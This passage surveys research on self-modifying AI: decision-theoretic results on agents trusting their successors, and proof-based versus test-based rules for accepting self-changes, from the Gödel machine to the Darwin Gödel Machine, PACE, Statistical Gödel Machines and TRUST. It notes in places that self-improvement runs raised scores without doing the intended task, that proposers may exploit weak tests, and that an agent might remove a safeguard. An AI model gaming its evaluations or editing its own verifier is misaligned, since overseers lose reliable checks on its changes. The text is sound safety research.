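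The designer also has to define "safe" carefully. Because $A_1$ no longer proves anything about what its successors will achieve, the rules don't prevent individually harmless actions from adding up to harm. For example, if each agent is allowed to use a little electricity, a chain of a million agents could use far too much. A definition of safety that covers combined effects would help, but it would make the proofs harder.

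These drawbacks seem acceptable for many purposes. A successor can still have a faster search, better hardware and more knowledge of its surroundings while keeping the same small checker. Milawa's ten switches of proof checker worked much like this, since every new checker had to be faithful to the original logic. The fixed rule is less suitable if the designer expects the agents to become better judges of logic than the designer is, because it prevents them from applying that judgement to T itself.

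### Agents that weigh probabilities

All these constructions assume that the agent acts only on proofs. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would approve their successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

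Trust can be defined without mentioning proof. One decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when offered a particular set of modifications. An agent's properties tile if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones. The hope is that this definition will eventually help with people's trust in AI systems, and with AI systems that let people change them.

Many agents fail this test. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. But once you have seen heads, paying costs you $10 and gains you nothing, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would want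 to modify itself so that it pays.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this reason for self-modification. The agent pays because it picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. UDT 1.0 chooses an action only for the observation it has just made, while UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation.

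Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They assume the world is fair, meaning that the agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron and behave differently afterwards, or it could pretend to use the iron and then behave as the rewired robot would have. An outside observer sees the same thing in both cases, so in a fair world both policies are worth the same.

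The proof is simple, but it has little to do with trust, because the agent chooses all its future actions in a single calculation and never has to rely on a later decision it can't predict. The agent therefore doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle, and no powerful agent could work out its entire policy in advance.

UDT 1.0 does put off later decisions until they arise, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. Always pressing green is the better policy, but an agent that thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red the other time expects to earn more by pressing red now. It would gain from modifying itself to press green both times.

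Any result for UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that such problems don't arise. In the most informative of their theorems, Demski and colleagues make five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't cause further self-modifications.
- Modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then acting in the new way anyway.
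- The agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best later action it could fix now. They call this "Faith in Joint Argmax".
- The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the best one in combination with its best present action.
- The agent is certain that it will choose its later action by UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which action that will be.

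The proof shows that some ordinary action is at least as good as a given self-modification. By the fairness assumption, the self-modification is worth the same as an ordinary action now plus a particular later action. That combination can't be worth more than the best possible one. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the later choice to its own search for the best combination. By the coordination assumption, that search has the same result as UDT 1.0's own choice, which the agent knows it will make anyway.

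Faith in Joint Argmax serves the same purpose as reflection did for the agent that acts on proofs. It requires the agent to value "whatever I choose later" at least as highly as the best later action it could fix now. If the agent estimated that fixed action at 20 points and its later choice at only 15, it would rather fix the action now. Demski and colleagues consider this assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

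They also admit that the limits on self-modification are severe, since a real program that rewrites its code changes its response to far more than one observation. Another weakness they admit is that the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. The 2013 method with open intervals could supply these without contradiction, but no program can compute them.

The conclusion is also weaker than the one $A_1$ was looking for. It is only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so the agent may still do so when it is indifferent. It also doesn't imply that the agent's later actions will be safe, because an agent with a harmful goal could meet all five assumptions and would have no reason to change either.

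### Learning to expect good choices

The five assumptions describe an agent that knows the consequences of everything it believes. For a more realistic agent, Demski and colleagues would like to start from logical induction, which learns from experience which sentences to believe. But a logical inductor's initial probabilities can be almost anything, and an agent following UDT does what it would have committed to at the start, so it would be acting on its least informed beliefs.

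They think it should use later information wherever this helps, and illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and you first see some practice tosses. If the predictor asks only what you would have done after these particular tosses, you should estimate the bias from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and treat the coin as fair. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor with some extra conditions could reason this way about its own calculations, but they have not proved it.

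*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up written after September 2025, claims to weaken the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption. It lets the agent underestimate its later choice by some amount ε, and shows that the agent then never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. This result follows directly from the original proof, because that proof uses the assumption only once. The follow-up then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns what its choices are worth. Under further conditions, the average strength of its preference for self-modification shrinks towards zero.

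One set of conditions concerns the agent's environment and policy. For instance, what the agent does in one situation must give no information about what it does in the other. Alternatively, the agent can try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It doesn't need to try self-modifications, because pretending to have made them is worth the same.

For the register agent, this means occasionally writing wrong numbers on purpose. If it does so on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, it makes seven deliberate errors in a million days and loses 7,000 points, or 0.007 points a day. That is a small loss for learning what its choices are worth, but deliberate errors would be unacceptable if a single one could cause a disaster.

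An average that shrinks to zero can also include rare days when the agent strongly prefers to modify itself, and one such day may be enough to remove a safeguard. The agent couldn't learn from experience whether a permanent change was a good idea because, as Demski and colleagues note, it never observes all the consequences.

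## Must a self-modifying program prove that each change is safe?

A program that rewrites its own code needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. It can require a proof that a change will help, or it can try the change and measure the results. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that requires proofs. The self-modifying AI systems of the past few years rely on tests instead.

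### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine's software has two parts. One part interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs that some rewrite of the software would be worthwhile. A rewrite can replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

The proofs start from axioms that the designer supplies. They describe:

- the hardware, for example that the counter pointing to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere
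- rewards and costs, for example that a certain input signal is worth 3 points
- the environment, where the designer may know only a set of possible probability distributions
- mathematics, including arithmetic and probability
- the exact code the machine starts with, which is not circular because a program can contain instructions for printing itself
- the goal, typically to maximise the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

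The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs and can also propose rewrites. It looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which states that running the proposed rewrite at time t has higher expected utility than carrying on without it. If the machine finds such a proof before t, it waits until t and runs the rewrite.

If the machine carries on without the rewrite, it can keep searching for better ones. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected reward from 100 to 110, but another hour of searching would lead to one worth 130 after costs. Carrying on is then worth 130, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning that running it is worth more than waiting for an alternative. However, the machine may never rewrite itself, because it has to ignore any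 rewrite for which it can't prove the target theorem.

### What the optimality result takes for granted

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine never checks. If they were inconsistent, the machine could prove every target theorem, including one about a rewrite that erases the software.

The axioms about the hardware and the environment must be true as well as consistent. If they leave out overheating, the machine could prove that doubling its processor speed is worthwhile, and then burn out.

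The machine assumes its axioms without proof and verifies only the change. It may replace its axioms, but only after proving from the old ones that the replacement is useful, and a mistake in the old axioms can make that conclusion false too. The designer still needs evidence for the axioms beyond the machine's own proofs.

It is also unclear how much the machine could prove about its own later rewrites. Schmidhuber says that the proof for the first rewrite must already take all later ones into account, which is meant to stop them from being destructive, but this doesn't explain how the machine could prove so much. He suggests, for instance, that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes. But a faster searcher mainly makes later rewrites happen sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. The machine would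 have to trust proofs it hasn't found yet, so it seems to face the Löbian obstacle. Speeding up the part that deals with the environment doesn't raise this problem.

The search is also difficult in practice. Schmidhuber's method is slower than the fastest proof-writing program by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. If the program has 100 instructions, each chosen from ten possible ones, the factor is around $10^{100}$. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a Gödel machine wasn't feasible until agents built on large language models (LLMs) appeared. Those agents replace the proof with tests, so they aren't Gödel machines in the original sense.

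### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It improves coding agents, programs that use an LLM to read, write and run code. An agent can edit its own tools and working methods but not the LLM. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that such edits help. A new testing tool, for example, might help one LLM and confuse another, and nobody has axioms for predicting which will happen.

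The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each of the 80 rounds on a benchmark goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many children are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
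3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

A low score therefore makes a change less likely to have descendants but doesn't eliminate it. Keeping low-scoring changes was useful, because the line leading to the best agent on one benchmark included two drops in score.

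On SWE-bench, which uses tasks from existing Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to select it. The starting agent scored about the same on those 50 tasks as on the full benchmark, so part of the gap between 38.0% and 30.7% probably comes from selecting an agent that was lucky on those tasks.

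Zhang and colleagues found that the full system outperformed two simplified versions. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agents did not help produce further improvements, and gains soon levelled off. The second had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so a bad change held back all later agents. The full system's improvements also carried over to a different LLM. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

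The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the researchers monitored their changes. The agents also couldn't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Even so, some self-improvement runs have raised the score without doing the intended task.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

A high score doesn't show that an agent is a good starting point for further changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues at the Saudi university KAUST introduced in 2025, is therefore designed to evaluate an agent by the performance of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the system draws a random success rate for each agent from the rates that would fit its clade's record, then expands the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few descendants has a wide range of plausible rates, so it is still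 chosen sometimes.

Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-run productivity of every clade would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The actual system can only estimate this productivity from the descendants it has produced so far, so *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as an approximation to the ideal.

Other successors let agents edit more of the system. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, for example, can also change the procedure that generates their changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*.

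It can be hard to tell whether one of these systems is better than another. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that the weakest of the top five agents from the Group-Evolving Agents system scored 58.3%, while the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7%. On a 60-task test, the size Zhang and colleagues used at one stage for SWE-bench, that difference would be one task.

### Testing each change more carefully

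The simplest rule is to keep a change whenever the score goes up. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) compares this to a scientist who tests many hypotheses on the same data and publishes whatever looks significant. If a program tries hundreds of useless changes on the same few tasks, some will score higher by luck, and it will keep them.

*SAGE* (2026) adds that an average score can hide lost abilities. If a change lets the agent solve six new tasks but makes it fail five that it used to solve, the score still goes up by one task. SAGE therefore compares results task by task and gives losses extra weight.

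PACE treats the decision as a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and only tasks that exactly one of them solves count. The program starts with $1 and, on each task that counts, bets half its money that the new version is the one that succeeds. A win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, and the program accepts the change if its money reaches $20. Eight wins in a row are enough, but with two losses it needs eleven wins. If the new version is no better, the program can't expect to make money, so the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20.

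ZayxShawn tested this on small LLMs whose instructions another LLM kept editing. When no real improvement was available, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help. PACE accepted almost none. When one large improvement was available, PACE accepted only that change.

However, the 5% limit applies to each candidate change separately, so if a program tests 1,000 useless changes, PACE may accept as many as 50 of them on average.

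### One error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help. They start with a total budget δ, say 5%, and allow the kth test an error probability of

$$\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

The first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second about 0.83% and the third about 0.42%. These probabilities add up to at most 5%, however many tests follow. The chance of at least one error can't exceed their sum, whether or not the errors are independent.

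The drawback is that later changes need ever stronger evidence. The thousandth test is allowed an error rate of only about 1 in 20 million. Wu and colleagues calculated that, with at most 512 observations, a test with a fixed error rate of 5% had a 28.7% chance of accepting a modest real improvement. At the error rate their budget allows for the tenth test, the chance was only 4.6%. They also show that if there is a limit to how strong each test's evidence can be, a shrinking budget of this kind will almost certainly allow only finitely many changes.

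In one experiment, programs adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method. Of 2,000 runs that kept any change that looked better on eight tasks, 76.5% accepted at least one change that didn't help. With the budget, no runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took almost nine times as many evaluations. A fixed 5% limit per test also produced no errors and took slightly fewer evaluations than the budget. In a set of simulations, the budget led to worse final results than the fixed limit, and nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference.

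Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. Training it further at a lower learning rate raised its accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and the system accepted the new version. A second change had looked slightly better in preliminary tests, but in 25,000 fresh comparisons it won 401 times and lost 405 times, so the system rejected it.

The guarantee requires a fixed goal, valid test data and a protected verification layer. The program can't edit the tests, the acceptance rule or the record of how much of its budget it has used. Unlike a Gödel machine, which may rewrite its own proof searcher, this system may not rewrite its verifier.

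*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a related system that also spreads one error budget over an unlimited series of changes. The paper acknowledges that the system's overall design has no safety proof, because the program that proposes changes may learn to exploit weaknesses in the tests. The system may also reject changes indefinitely.

### Allowing some bad changes

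*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that allows more errors in exchange for faster progress. TRUST limits the expected share of accepted changes that lower the true score by at least a chosen amount. In the main experiments, the expected share of accepted changes that lowered the score by 10 percentage points or more was at most 30%. The guarantee assumes that reusing test tasks inflates the results by no more than a set correction.

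They ran 30 rounds with each combination of two LLMs and three benchmarks. An average of 45.6% of accepted changes brought no real improvement when the rule was to keep whatever scored higher, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. Two versions of the method by Wu and colleagues together accepted only three changes across all the runs.

Yet the simple rule raised the score by about 23.6 points on average, nearly as much as TRUST's 24.8. Most of the simple rule's bad changes evidently did little lasting harm on these tasks.

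The tolerance can also allow a gradual decline. A change that lowers performance by nine points doesn't count as an error, so five such changes could lower it by 45 points without violating the guarantee. Researchers studying updates to medical prediction software call this gradual decline bio-creep.

### How sure must the program be?

Small doubts about individual changes add up, as do a designer's small doubts about individual axioms. If each of 1,000 changes has a 99.9% chance of being safe and the risks are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is about 37%.

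For a 99% chance that all 1,000 changes are safe, each would need about a 99.999% chance of being safe. For the same overall chance with a billion changes, each could have only about a 1 in 100 billion chance of being unsafe.

Some researchers conclude that a program that changes itself many times needs proofs that the changes are safe. They imagine a human mind running on a computer and trying to make a billion small improvements to itself. If it relied on careful but ordinary judgement, it would either make a serious mistake or stop long before the billionth change, because it couldn't be sure enough of each one.

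That much certainty would be hard to get from testing. To be 95% confident that a change causes a disaster less than once in 100,000 uses, the program needs about 300,000 independent tests without a disaster. It needs the same number again for each later change, and the tests must resemble the situations in which the program will run.

The calculation above leaves out another advantage of proofs. If the designer is 99.9% sure that the axioms and the proof checker are right, and the axioms cover everything that matters, then the chance that all 1,000 proved changes are safe is still at least 99.9%. The doubt doesn't grow with the number of changes, because every proof depends on the same axioms and checker. But a single false axiom could undermine all the changes at once.

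Critics reply that the program can choose changes that are easy to reason about. It might replace a slow sorting method with a faster one and prove that both always produce the same list. It could also divide its possible states into a finite number of groups and list every group that each one might lead to, including any it cannot rule out. A finite calculation can then confirm that no path leads to a forbidden group. Software engineers already use such methods on complicated programs, and these methods do not require the program to prove its own theory sound.

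Defenders of the work on the Löbian obstacle answer that these methods apply when we know what the new program does. They worry about a program that designs another, which designs a third, and so on until nobody can follow the details. We then have to argue that each program will reason correctly about the next. The critics find this too abstract and want a realistic example in which the obstacle prevents a useful change. They also point out that people predict one another fairly well without formal proofs. The defenders agree that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but doubt that it is reliable enough for a billion changes.

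Both sides have a point, but about different changes. The 37% figure matters most if one bad change can ruin the whole system. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a bad change usually produces one poor agent, and the earlier ones remain in the archive. Requiring proof there would rule out nearly every useful change in order to prevent mistakes the system can survive. The case for proof is stronger when a change disables the tests or deletes the archive, because the program may be unable to recover.

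A proof also covers only what somebody has formalised. The proof about sorting shows that the lists are the same, but not that the new method leaves enough memory for the rest of the program. For an agent built on an LLM, nobody can yet formalise most of what matters, so there is often no formal statement to prove.

It therefore seems reasonable to require a proof, or a barrier the program can't cross, for the parts that make recovery possible, and to test everything else. But this division is safe only while the program works somewhere its mistakes can't do irreversible harm. Elsewhere, a change could pass the tests, leave the verifier unchanged, and still cause a disaster.

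| Approach | What it assumes | What it checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Its axioms about mathematics, hardware, environment and goal are true | A proof that a rewrite is worth more than carrying on | It finds no proof, or a false axiom lets through a harmful rewrite |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding tests measure the ability to improve code | Whether the new agent can still edit code, and its score | Luck or shortcuts raise the score |
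| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Descendants' results so far indicate an agent's potential | Scores across an agent's clade | Too few descendants give a misleading estimate |
| PACE | Each comparison is a fair test of the change | Each change separately, with at most a 5% chance of accepting a useless one | Errors add up over a long run |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Valid test data, a fixed goal and a protected verifier | Each change, with at most a 5% chance of any error in the whole run | It rejects real improvements and can miss rare disasters |
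| TRUST | Reused tests inflate results only slightly | Each change, so that at most 30% of those accepted are expected to cost 10 points or more | Many smaller losses add up |
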